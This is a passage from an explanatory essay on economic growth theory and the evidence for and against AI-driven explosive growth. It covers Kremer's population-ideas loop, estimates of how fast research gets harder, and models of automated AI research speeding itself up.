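| 1750–1850 | 720 million | 0.5% |
| 1850–1900 | 1.2 billion | 0.8% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.8 billion | 0.7% |

The fit is far from perfect (the first millennium AD was slower than the one before it), but larger populations have mostly grown faster.

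Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains this with two assumptions. The first is that technology grows faster when there are more people, because more people have more ideas and everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. The second, from the eighteenth-century economist Thomas Malthus, is that whenever technology improves, population grows until income per person falls back to near subsistence. A better plow therefore leads to more farmers, some of whom invent further improvements. Jones (2023), in the lecture slides *How I Work and Other Random Points*, summarizes this as "people produce ideas and ideas produce people".

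Let A be the level of technology, N the population, and θ the weight of land in production. Income per person is proportional to A × N^(−θ), because each person produces less when more people share the same land. If income per person stays at subsistence, N must be proportional to A^(1/θ). With θ at one-half, for example, doubling technology quadruples the population. Population therefore grows 1/θ times as fast as technology. If technology's growth rate is proportional to N, population's growth rate is too, which makes population growth hyperbolic.

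Kremer also used a natural experiment to test whether more people means more ideas. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and some smaller islands off from Eurasia and Africa. His theory predicts that the regions with the most people at the time of separation would be the most technologically advanced when Europeans reconnected them after 1500. Five such regions rank in exactly the same order by technology as by initial population, a match that chance alone would produce once in 120 tries. But Davidson points out that Eurasia also seems to have started with better plants and animals to domesticate, and five regions are too few to separate the two explanations.

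Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits a single equation to world output since 10,000 BC. The growth rate depends on the level of output raised to some power, with random shocks, and Roodman estimates the power from the data. Most observations fall near the middle of the model's predicted range. Extrapolated forward, the model implies that output will almost certainly become infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman finds this implausible and concludes more modestly that the world economy tends toward instability over the long run, not steady growth. If output also uses up natural resources, explosive growth can turn into collapse.

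### Why the acceleration stopped

World output since 1960 has grown more slowly than Roodman's equation predicts, and so has income per person in the richest countries since 1900. Davidson attributes this shortfall to the demographic transition, which began around 1880, when families in the industrial countries started having fewer children even as they grew richer. Extra output then made people richer and better educated but no longer increased their number, which broke the loop from ideas to people to more ideas.

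On this account, the same mechanism explains both the long acceleration and the steady 2 percent growth that followed. Growth sped up while higher output could increase the population. After that stopped, the number of researchers grew at a fairly even pace for other reasons, and technology did too. Machines that could do people's work, including research, would restore the feedback, because output could buy more AI systems as it once supported more people.

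This explanation makes the last 150 years, when labor was not an accumulable input, much weaker evidence against a takeoff than they first appear. But Roodman's date of 2047 comes from a curve fitted as if the loop had never broken. Since it did break, we can't infer from the ancient data when machines will be able to restore it, and the forecast of an explosion in the 2040s shouldn't count as evidence on its own.

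*Explosive growth from AI automation* adds that the same theory predicts a ceiling on past growth. Long-run output growth should be of the same order as the fastest population growth, around 3 percent a year. Actual growth has matched this prediction, but many other theories could also accommodate a 3 percent ceiling.

### A smooth curve or one big break?

The figures for early periods are estimates, since no one counted the world's population in 5000 BC or measured its output. The data from before 1500 are too uncertain to establish the shape of the growth curve. Growth clearly rose between 1500 and 1900, but the researcher Ben Garfinkel has argued that one slow transition over those centuries would produce that rise without any tendency for growth to accelerate before or after it.

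Kremer's five regions are evidence for the smooth curve, but growth around the Industrial Revolution was much faster than Roodman's own equation predicts, which is evidence for a break. Davidson concludes that the feedback between people and ideas was probably important, but that something structural also changed around 1800.

The choice matters less for AI than one might expect, because if growth has already stepped up once or twice (farming may have been an earlier case), anyone who rules out another step has to explain why. A stronger objection to expecting AI to speed up growth comes from some economists who believe that institutions, such as secure property rights, set the pace of growth. If they are right, a larger population was not the main reason growth sped up, and adding billions of artificial minds might raise growth less than the loop suggests. Erdil and Besiroglu give this view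 some weight but think the argument from automation still holds, because it also follows from models of recent growth.

### When land stopped mattering

The Industrial Revolution is the best precedent for an economic regularity that held for centuries and then failed. Until about 1600, English wages rose only when the population fell. Survivors of the plague were better off, but their descendants grew poorer as the population recovered, because the same fields had to feed more people. In estimates of English productivity published in 2025, Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson find essentially no growth before 1600, considerable growth over the next two centuries and then a sharp acceleration. Wages grew more in the 60 years after 1800 than in the 200 years before.

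The economy may have taken off because it stopped depending on land. A preindustrial economy got most of its energy from land, as firewood, food for workers and fodder for horses. Coal needs very little land, and with steam engines it could replace all three as a source of energy. Adding 45 percent more people to the same land lowers output per person by 17 percent if land has a weight of one-half in production, but by less than 4 percent if its weight is one-tenth.

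Rents support this reading. After 1750, population, capital and eventually wages all grew quickly, which in the old economy would have made land scarce and raised rents sharply. Instead, rents stayed nearly flat. Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke also found that being near a coalfield explains much of the growth of European cities, but only after 1750. It's harder to show that substitution was the main cause of growth, because productivity had been rising for 150 years before steam mattered much, and better technology made the substitution possible.

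Kremer's loop and the escape from land are more compatible than the debate between them suggests. With diminishing returns to research included, population growth accelerates only if λ/θ > β. This is the explosion condition for automated research, λ/(1−α) > β, with land in the place of labor. In both cases, the left side is λ divided by the weight of the input the economy can't produce more of. The table applies this condition to four stages of history, with λ = 1, β = 3.1 and illustrative weights.

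| Stage | What output cannot increase | Its weight | λ divided by the weight | Does growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Land | 0.5 | 2 | No |
| Early industry | Land | 0.1 | 10 | Yes |
| After the demographic transition | Labor | 0.67 | 1.5 | No |
| Full automation | Natural resources | 0.05 | 20 | Yes |

The first row is hard to reconcile with a smooth acceleration since 10,000 BC. Either ideas came more easily to early farmers than they do to modern researchers, or land mattered less than assumed in the table, or most of the acceleration came late. The third row represents today's economy. Coal removed one bottleneck, and about a century later falling birth rates created another.

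A technology that replaces scarce labor can end a very old regularity, as happened with land. But land had only a few main uses, such as growing food, fuel and fiber, while people do thousands of different jobs, and any that machines can't do may keep limiting the rest. Land rents also reflected the change as it happened, whereas labor's share of income has not fallen much so far in the 2020s. And the AI industry still needs a lot of people to build data centers, run chip factories and connect power plants. If that remains true, spending more on AI will raise the demand for labor instead of replacing it. There seems to be no careful estimate yet of how much labor the whole supply chain uses, or whether the amount per unit of computing is falling.

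The size of the Industrial Revolution's effect on growth is also a reason for caution. It was a takeoff by any reasonable definition, but it raised growth in income per person from almost nothing to only about 2 percent a year, over several generations.

Wages would not have given much warning either. In England they stagnated between 1750 and 1800, while the population grew by about 45 percent. Under the old pattern, wages should have fallen as the population grew, but their stagnation must have looked like that pattern continuing.

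## Are ideas getting harder to find?

If β were 1 instead of 3.1, automating research alone would set off explosive growth, even if people still did most of the production. This makes β one of the most important numbers in models of AI-driven growth. The estimate of 3.1 comes mainly from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper repeats Charles Jones's 1995 comparison of growth rates with the number of researchers, first for the whole economy and then for single products, diseases and firms.

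Measuring research productivity requires a count of effective researchers, which the study gets by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the earnings of college-educated men. Clancy gives an example in a review also called *Are ideas getting harder to find?* An industry that spent $20 million on R&D in 1950, when scientists earned $20,000, had 1,000 effective researchers. If it spent $80 million in 2000, when scientists earned $80,000, it still had 1,000. It may have employed only 500 scientists in each year and spent the rest of the money on equipment. Dividing by wages also adjusts roughly for talent, since less able researchers tend to earn less.

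In this accounting, an "idea" is anything that raises technology by a fixed percentage. Bloom, Jones and colleagues call this definition convenient in the working-paper version (2017), and admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35 percent a year. That rate held from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers at the main chip companies and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold. Each researcher in 2014 therefore contributed one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate as a researcher in 1971. The size of the increase depends on whose research is counted. It is 8-fold if the big companies' research is weighted by the share of their patents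 that concern semiconductors, and 26-fold under a broader definition.

### From falling research productivity to β

If research productivity falls only because technology has advanced, β is easy to calculate:

β = annual fall in research productivity ÷ annual growth of technology

This is the steady-growth formula rearranged, with λ set to 1. For chips, an 18-fold fall over 43 years is 6.7 percent a year (ln 18 = 2.89, and 2.89/43 = 0.067). Dividing 6.7 by 35 gives a β of about 0.2.

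For the whole US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while TFP growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or about 5 percent a year. TFP grew by about 1.5 percent a year, which makes β a little more than 3. The table shows the estimates for other cases. The crop estimates are ranges because the study measures research effort in two ways, first counting only research on breeding and then adding research on pests and diseases.

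| What researchers were improving | Period | Annual fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 6.2–9.9% | 4.5–7.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 4.4–7.3% | 3.8–6.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 3.3–6.1% | 3.7–6.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | from a 3.4% fall to a 1.3% rise | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Sales of listed US firms | three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 |
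| TFP of the US economy | 1930–2015 | about 5% | 3.1–3.4 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the lowest positive β. Chip technology doubled every two years, and each doubling raised the research needed for the next by about 15 percent. TFP takes more than four decades to double, and each doubling raises the research needed for the next more than eightfold. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept expanding chip research so quickly because chips have many uses.

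The two values of β aren't directly comparable, though, because a chip with twice as many transistors isn't necessarily worth twice as much. If a chip's value rose with the square root of its transistor count, value would grow half as fast as the count, and β would be 0.4 instead of 0.2. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, also measure progress by the chip industry's TFP and get about 0.3. For the whole economy, the appendix finds a β of 2.5 or 2.6 with other ways of adjusting for wages. With β between 2.5 and 3.4, machines would have to do 60 to 71 percent of production before automated research led to explosive growth.

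Steady growth lets us estimate only the ratio of β to λ, and the explosion condition depends on that same ratio, so assuming a lower λ does not make the condition easier to meet. If λ were 0.75, the β that fits the data would fall from 3.1 to about 2.3, leaving the ratio unchanged.

### Medicine, firms and new products

In medicine, the number of new drugs that US regulators approve each year has shown little trend since 1970, while the industry's research effort has risen ninefold. New drugs per effective researcher fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, so the overall fall by 2014 was fivefold. Bloom and colleagues also compare the years of life saved from cancer and heart disease with the number of scientific papers or clinical trials on each disease. By both measures, research productivity fell over the full period, but for some cancers it rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, which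 suggests that progress in a field can become easier before it becomes harder.

The evidence on firms comes from listed companies and uses sales growth as a proxy for new ideas. Among 469 companies with data for three decades, research effort rose by a factor of 3.8 and research productivity fell by a factor of 9.2. Only about 12 percent of them became more productive at research. Some of this decline may have little to do with ideas, because young companies often grow quickly and slow down as they mature.

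These narrow cases address an objection to using figures for the whole economy. In models such as Peretto's, each product gets a constant amount of research, however many researchers there are, and improves at a constant rate. But research on corn and computer chips rose many times over without making either improve faster.

Research productivity might not be falling overall if progress comes mainly from inventing new kinds of products, as when cars replaced horses, and such inventions are not getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues reply that the figures for the whole economy include new products and still show a decline. They concede that research into wholly new products could have stayed equally productive if the amount of it had never grown, but they think such a lack of growth is unlikely in an economy with a growing population.

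### Is a constant percentage the right yardstick?

Many critics reject the definition of an idea as a fixed percentage improvement. An early commenter in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why that should be the benchmark. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, shows that for computer chips the definition determines whether research productivity fell or rose. Researchers became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014 if each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, but 64,197 times more productive if each idea adds a fixed *number* of transistors. The second figure is so large because the yearly increase in transistors per chip was over a million times as large at the end of the period as at the start.

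Clancy gives a less dramatic example. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research was roughly constant and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. As yields rose from about 100 bushels to 150, annual growth fell from 1.5 percent to 1 percent. Some people focus on the constant gain in bushels and see a steady stream of ideas, while others focus on the growth rate and see a decline.

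For growth models, the dispute is mostly about words. If β is 1 in the idea production function, constant research effort produces constant absolute gains, because the growth rate halves whenever the level doubles. Steady gains of 1.5 bushels from steady research therefore imply a β of 1. Both calculations for computer chips imply a β of 0.2. Raising the millionfold increase to the power 0.2 gives about 16, close to the 18-fold fall, and raising it to the power 0.8 gives about 63,000, close to the 64,197-fold rise. When β is between 0 and 1, the same research effort produces larger absolute gains but smaller percentage gains as the level rises.

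But the corn example does cast doubt on the estimates for crops. It implies a β of about 1, whereas the table gives 4.5 or more. The estimates differ because they count different things as research. Spending on corn breeding rose steeply, while spending on agricultural research as a whole did not. The online appendix puts β at about 1.5 for US agriculture as a whole, using broad productivity figures and the same alternative wage adjustments. The high values for single crops probably reflect researchers moving between topics more than the rate at which better seeds are becoming harder to find.

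Guzey and colleagues also object that the study measures progress in percentages for chips and crops but in years of life for medicine. By changing the assumed link between ideas and life expectancy, they turn a 1.9-fold fall in the productivity of cancer research into a 1.2-fold rise. They list four assumptions about chip research, including a decline in the talent it attracts, that would together reverse the 18-fold fall in its productivity, though they think chip progress has almost certainly become harder.

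Their complaint that TFP is a poor measure of technological progress is more serious, since the whole-economy β is estimated from TFP. US TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. TFP also changes with recessions, the shift of spending toward services and how well the economy matches workers to jobs. It barely captures free services such as Wikipedia.

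An error of this kind could matter a great deal. If technology had grown twice as fast as TFP throughout, β would be about 1.55 instead of 3.1. Automated research would then lead to explosive growth once machines did about 35 percent of production, barely more than today's capital share of one-third. No plausible correction would reduce β to zero, however, because that would require growth to have risen about as much as research effort, which increased 23-fold. In models where higher output funds more research, growth in measured output may also be closer to the right quantity than growth in everything people value, because unmeasured benefits, such as those of a free encyclopedia, don't fund research.

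### Patents per research dollar

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separates how research produces ideas from how ideas produce growth, two steps that Bloom and colleagues combine. It uses patents as its count of ideas and matches those from 1977 to 2021 to Census Bureau records on private US employers. The records show the familiar pattern, with research spending roughly tripling after inflation while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

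The number of patents per research dollar, however, rose to about 1.5 times its initial level. Patents weighted by how often other firms cited them also rose relative to spending, as did "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. The rise in breakthrough patents was uneven, with a surge in the middle of the period followed by a decline.

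Earlier studies found declines partly because they looked at listed companies, whose patents per research dollar fell while their share of all US patents shrank. Manufacturers received more than 70 percent of patents in the 1970s and 30 percent in the 2010s, as the share going to firms in software, wholesale and professional services grew.

Fort and colleagues also compare each firm with itself over time. Doubling a firm's R&D spending went with about 20 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 39 percent more by the 2010s. The extra spending may not have caused the extra patents, since a promising discovery can lead a firm both to spend more and to patent more. One version of the test also supports the view that ideas are getting harder to find, because the average number of patents per firm declines over the decades after accounting for R&D spending. Only 2 of the 18 versions show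 such a decline, but this one uses the plainest measures of both research and ideas.

In the other step, from ideas to growth, patents remained at least as useful to the firms that owned them. A firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster could expect sales per worker to grow 1.2 points faster in 1977–1982 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–2017. The slowdown therefore had another cause. The table divides the five-year sales growth of patenting firms into the parts predicted by their own patents and by employment, and the rest. It omits 1987–1992 because the addition of financial firms to the data inflated growth in that period.

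| Period | Sales growth over five years | From patents | From employment | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1982 | −5% | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–1987 | 12% | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1992–1997 | 11% | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15% | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–2007 | 10% | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–2012 | −6% | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–2017 | 6% | 2 | 5 | −1 |

The last column turns negative after 2007, which is the basis for the claim that growth, not ideas, has become harder to find. But it was far lower in 1977–1982, a period with deep recessions. In a separate calculation for sales per worker, the growth that patents don't explain rises until the early 1990s, then falls to about its starting level. So the evidence shows a long decline from a peak, with recessions at both ends of the data, and it is hard to call that a steady decline over four decades.

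The yardstick problem also arises here, because the two steps measure ideas differently. The research step counts patents per dollar, while the growth step uses the percentage growth of each firm's patent stock. If the total stock of patents grew by more than a factor of 1.5, which requires growth of only about 1 percent a year for forty years, then a research dollar bought a smaller percentage increase at the end than at the start. If the stock tripled, for example, the percentage increase per dollar would have halved, which implies a β of about 0.6. Patentable ideas would then have become harder to find by the definition that growth models use, though much less so than a β of 3.1 implies.

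Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates don't guarantee that more research raises the growth rate of patents. They reply that the total US patent stock has been growing faster as it has become larger. But research spending also rose, so the faster growth is compatible with a positive β.

A count of patents also doesn't measure how much each one is worth. If every patent improved technology by a fixed percentage, patents per dollar would be the right measure, and ideas would have become easier to find. Many inventions are never patented, because firms keep them secret or can't protect them. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that these inventions may matter more for growth than patented ones and may be getting scarcer.

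### From invention to output

If inventors are as productive as ever, something must be keeping their inventions from raising output. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of better seeds that farmers don't buy, perhaps because they haven't heard of them or consider them risky. Yields would stagnate, and Bloom and colleagues' method would record a failure of research.

The essay blames a decline in competition. Productivity rises when good firms improve and when they take customers from worse ones. Ryan Decker and others found that US firms improved about as fast as before, but the less productive ones gained market share. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates studied a related decline in the entry and growth of new firms, and they attribute most of it to laggards no longer catching up with the leaders in their industry. Nobody has established why, though market power and regulation are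 both candidates.

Rivalry between inventors could also explain the gap. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) uses Census data on US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and finds that an extra dollar of R&D adds much more to output than it once did, but that research also becomes obsolete sooner because rivals' research has improved too. If a firm spends $100 million a year on research and its past research loses 10 percent of its value annually, its research stock levels off at $1 billion. If the loss rises to 20 percent, the stock levels off at $500 million. Firms then have to do more research to keep their position, although customers still benefit when a better product replaces a good one.

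None of this refutes the estimate of 3.1 for the whole economy. Takeoff models depend on how much extra research it takes to raise output, whichever step causes the difficulty. Suppose that β for ideas alone is 0.6, but that the stock of ideas must grow by 5 percent to raise TFP by 1 percent. To double TFP, the stock must then grow 32-fold, and keeping up the same rate of growth afterwards takes 32^0.6, or 8, times as many researchers. The β for the economy is then 3, close to the published figure, even though β for ideas alone is only 0.6.

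It may not be possible to separate the two steps cleanly. Fort and colleagues suggest that some of the slower growth reflects weaker spillovers, meaning that firms gain less from one another's ideas. Large firms might be keeping competitors from using their inventions, or the inventions might have fewer uses elsewhere. In the second case, "growth is getting harder to find" and "ideas are getting harder to find" mean nearly the same thing.

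### What would change if machines did the research

If discovery is the obstacle, adding many AI researchers is the right remedy, though with steeply diminishing returns. With β at 3.1 and λ at 1, a hundred times as much research would eventually raise TFP about 4.4-fold, which would still be an enormous gain. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the economy needs more researchers and perhaps better ones, which AI might supply. The group, where Fort's co-author Nathan Goldschlag works, argues that the new evidence calls this into question.

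Even 4.4-fold could be too optimistic if the main obstacle comes after discovery. The historical β reflects an economy in which research expanded alongside the other things needed to put inventions to use, such as engineers, sales staff, new factories and customers willing to try something unfamiliar. AI that expanded research a hundredfold without expanding these would leave many inventions unused. Historical data can't show how many, because research has never expanded so far ahead of the rest of the economy. Automating the later steps as well would help, but automation alone can't remove a regulation or break up a monopoly.

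Some causes of falling research productivity might disappear if AI replaced human researchers. The economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors have been getting their first patent later in life and working in larger teams, apparently because there is more to learn before anyone can contribute. An AI system could learn a field once and then be copied, so this burden of knowledge would slow it much less. Clancy mentions other possible causes in human institutions, such as an aging scientific workforce and a preoccupation with citations. Automation could weaken those too, so β might be lower for machine research than for human research.

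Other causes would remain. If the easiest drugs and crop varieties have already been found, machines would face the same depleted supply. A trial that follows patients for five years would take just as long if a machine designed it. Faster research by everyone could also make inventions obsolete sooner, reducing the reward for making them. The finding that β is above zero is the most secure, because almost every field shows it and it is hard to imagine measurement errors large enough to remove it. The value of 3.1 is much less secure, because it combines the difficulty of making discoveries with the difficulty of using them, and automation would affect the two differently.

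The unit for measuring research effort would also need replacing. The number of effective researchers is R&D spending divided by a graduate's wage, which makes sense while people do most of the research and their wages reflect its cost. Once software does the work, a laboratory could do a thousand times as much research without spending more or hiring anyone, and this measure would not rise.

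## Could AI research speed itself up despite diminishing returns?

The β of 3.1 describes the whole economy, but diminishing returns seem to be much weaker in software and computer chips, which AI runs on. If AI mainly speeds up the research that makes AI better, using that β could hide the most important feedback.

### Four connected feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues put this feedback at the center of the model behind their six-year singularity. Software research lets the same chips do more work, and hardware research lets each dollar buy more computing power. General research raises productivity in the rest of the economy, which can then afford more chips. Growth becomes explosive if

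f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the automated share in one sector: production (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) or general research (A). Each kind of research has its own β, and 1−α is the labor share.

To see where the terms come from, suppose effective computing power, which combines the number of chips, their quality and the efficiency of the software, rises by 1 percent. Machines do a fraction f_H of the tasks in hardware research, so research effort there rises by f_H percent and chips eventually become f_H/β_H percent better. The software term works the same way. General research raises output, and its term is larger than f_A/β_A because investment in ordinary capital grows along with output. Machines in production raise output directly, and higher output pays for more chips. The four terms add up to the further gain in computing power caused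 by the first 1 percent. If that gain is more than 1 percent, each round of gains is larger than the last.

With β_S at 1, β_H at 0.2, β_A at 3.1 and a labor share of 60 percent, the condition becomes

f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.54f_A > 1

If machines did the same share of tasks in every sector, about 13 percent would be enough. If they worked only in software and hardware research, they would have to do 17 percent of the tasks there, or 20 percent if they worked only in hardware research. Automating all of software research and nothing else gives exactly 1, the borderline case in which progress neither speeds up nor fades. Automating all general research gives only 0.54, which is consistent with the earlier result that automated research can't cause an explosion by itself when β is 3.1.

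The six-year simulation starts with AI improving at recent rates. With all of software research and 5 percent of every other sector automated, the values above give a sum of 1.33. Software research contributes 1, which puts the model at the borderline of an explosion. Hardware research contributes 0.25 of the remaining 0.33, so automating 5 percent of it accounts for most of the excess over the borderline.

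### Will chips keep getting easier to improve?

The β_H of 0.2 comes from Moore's Law and may not hold for future chips. It would already be 0.4 if a chip's value rose only with the square root of its transistor count. Transistors also can't shrink below the size of a few atoms, so β_H will rise as they approach that limit unless engineers keep finding other ways to make chips better.

Chip designers have used computers for decades, but the published count of researchers misses how much those computers improved, because it values equipment at what it cost. Suppose machines already did 10 percent of the tasks in chip research while Moore's Law held. Those machines improved by about 35 percent a year, along with the chips inside them, so they would have added about 3.5 percentage points to the annual growth of research effort. Including this contribution raises β_H from 0.2 to about 0.3. Better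 chips were already helping people design better chips in the twentieth century, and Moore's Law stayed roughly exponential.

The table shows how the thresholds change with β_H. The other values stay as before.

| β_H | Share needed in every sector | In software and hardware research only | In hardware research only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% |
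| 3.1 | 35% | 76% | impossible |

Even if chips became as hard to improve as TFP, automating 35 percent of tasks everywhere would satisfy the condition. But the result would then depend much more on software.

The condition also leaves out how long each loop takes. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can use better software almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. An economy could meet the condition and still spend years waiting for factories. Much of the debate therefore concerns a "software-only" explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed.

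### How strong are the returns to software research?

Researchers who study software usually report the return to research, r, which equals λ/β_S. If r is 1, a permanent doubling of research effort eventually doubles software efficiency, halving the computing power needed for the same result. Once machines do all software research, progress speeds up by itself if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

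The best data come from computer chess, where ratings record the strength of programs year by year. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) finds a return of 0.825 for computer chess. For AI itself, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures research effort by the number of published papers and progress by a single average growth rate. Its central estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty includes values below 1.

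Ho and Whitfill also measure research effort using OpenAI's resources from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. Giving computing a two-thirds weight, they find that research effort grew nearly 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year, so r comes out slightly below 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, get a value of about 1 by assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple.

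In the table, machines have taken over all software research, λ is 1 and nothing else limits progress.

| Evidence | Return (r) | Change in the growth rate each time efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | −14% |
| OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 | −3% |
| Tripling of both efficiency and effort | 1.0 | none |
| AI papers, lowest central estimate | 1.2 | +12% |
| AI papers, highest central estimate | 1.9 | +39% |

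Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. If r instead matched the figure from chess, progress would slow gently from the start.

We can't say which case is right, because the measurements are too poor. Published estimates of growth in software efficiency range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year when the estimate covers every step of building a model. If research effort triples each year, these estimates imply returns from 0.4 to 2.1. Research effort is also hard to measure. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that most language models now use. Counting only OpenAI's resources misses academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise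 the estimated return.

Dividing one growth rate by another, as in the steady-growth formula, can also mislead. In chess, this method probably gives a return well above what the full data support. *Estimating Idea Production* finds the estimate for the whole economy similarly weak, because there is very little statistical evidence that measured research effort affects US TFP. *GATE* (2025), another model of AI automation, uses a software return of 1.25 but allows for about tenfold uncertainty in how strongly returns diminish.

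The idea production function may also not suit AI research. Economists designed it for an economy in which research effort grows by a few percent a year. It has no firm limit on parallel research, so with enough AI researchers it implies almost unlimited progress in five minutes. Most versions also use the number of AI researchers as an input, but much of the gain may come from researchers becoming smarter, and nobody knows how to convert greater intelligence into an equivalent number of researchers.

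### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. If a million automated researchers had to share today's chips, they might spend much of their time waiting for results.

In 2024, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing for research. After adjusting these figures, Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research effort. If the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labor is 1 and the supply of chips is fixed, better software increases only the labor part of research effort, which has a weight of one-third. That would divide every return by three, so even 1.9 would become 0.63, and a software-only explosion would fail at all of the central estimates.

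The outcome is different if chips can improve too. Suppose that in the four-sector model, experiments have a weight of two-thirds in software research, and better software provides more researchers but no more experiments. The six-year scenario then narrowly fails to explode. But raising automation outside software from 5 percent to just over 6 percent would restore the explosion, because better and more plentiful chips provide both researchers and experiments. If β_H were 1 instead of 0.2, automation outside software would have to reach about 16 percent. A shortage of computing for experiments therefore does more to delay an explosion than to prevent one, at least when the elasticity is 1. The delay matters for the six-year date because progress would have to wait for new chips.

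An elasticity below 1 would be a much bigger obstacle. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, these companies bought far more computing per employee. This implies an elasticity of about 2.6, which makes computing and researchers good substitutes.

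But the companies' largest models were also growing. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as those models, then experiments became more expensive relative to pay. Under that assumption, the estimated elasticity is about zero, which means extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. A software-only explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

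Neither estimate is reliable. They use only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used one-third as much computing for research as for training. By contrast, an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues says that OpenAI used 90 percent of its R&D computing in 2024 for experiments and similar work and only 10 percent for final training runs, though the two may classify computing differently. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate of zero could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot over the years.

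Even if computing and researchers are complements, software progress may speed up a lot before computing becomes a hard limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. If the elasticity were 0.5 and the two inputs had equal weights, an unlimited supply would at most double it. Companies' ratio of computing to staff has already changed enormously without progress stopping, which is some evidence against a very low elasticity for raw computing power. This evidence is weaker if research depends on experiments close to the size of the largest models.

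So the dispute is largely about whether small experiments can predict what works in large models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and automated researchers might get better at it. But improvements in algorithms have so far helped large models more than small ones. If the best methods work only in ever larger training runs, a company with a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop making progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that large models benefited more because companies expected to have more computing each year and so looked for methods suited to large training runs. If computing stopped growing, companies might look for and find other methods.

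Besides experiments, training time and data could also be bottlenecks. A large training run can take three months or more. Data could run short, especially in fields such as biology, where a model can't check its own answers as quickly as in mathematics or coding. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports guesses that companies already use about 20 percent of their computing to generate data. Davidson expects money to solve the problem, while Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, expects the need for data to slow any explosion.

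Some research tasks may remain beyond AI's abilities for a long time and hold back research as a whole. Davidson and colleagues find that these weak links don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI progress drives automation, with each 1 percent improvement in the technology shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage. But the model leaves out limits on computing for experiments and training, so it can't show whether faster automation would overcome both those limits and the weak links.

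### What AI companies reported in 2026

Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models carried out 26 percent of its AI research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If 26 percent were the automated share of software research in the condition above, it would add only 0.26 to a sum that must exceed 1.

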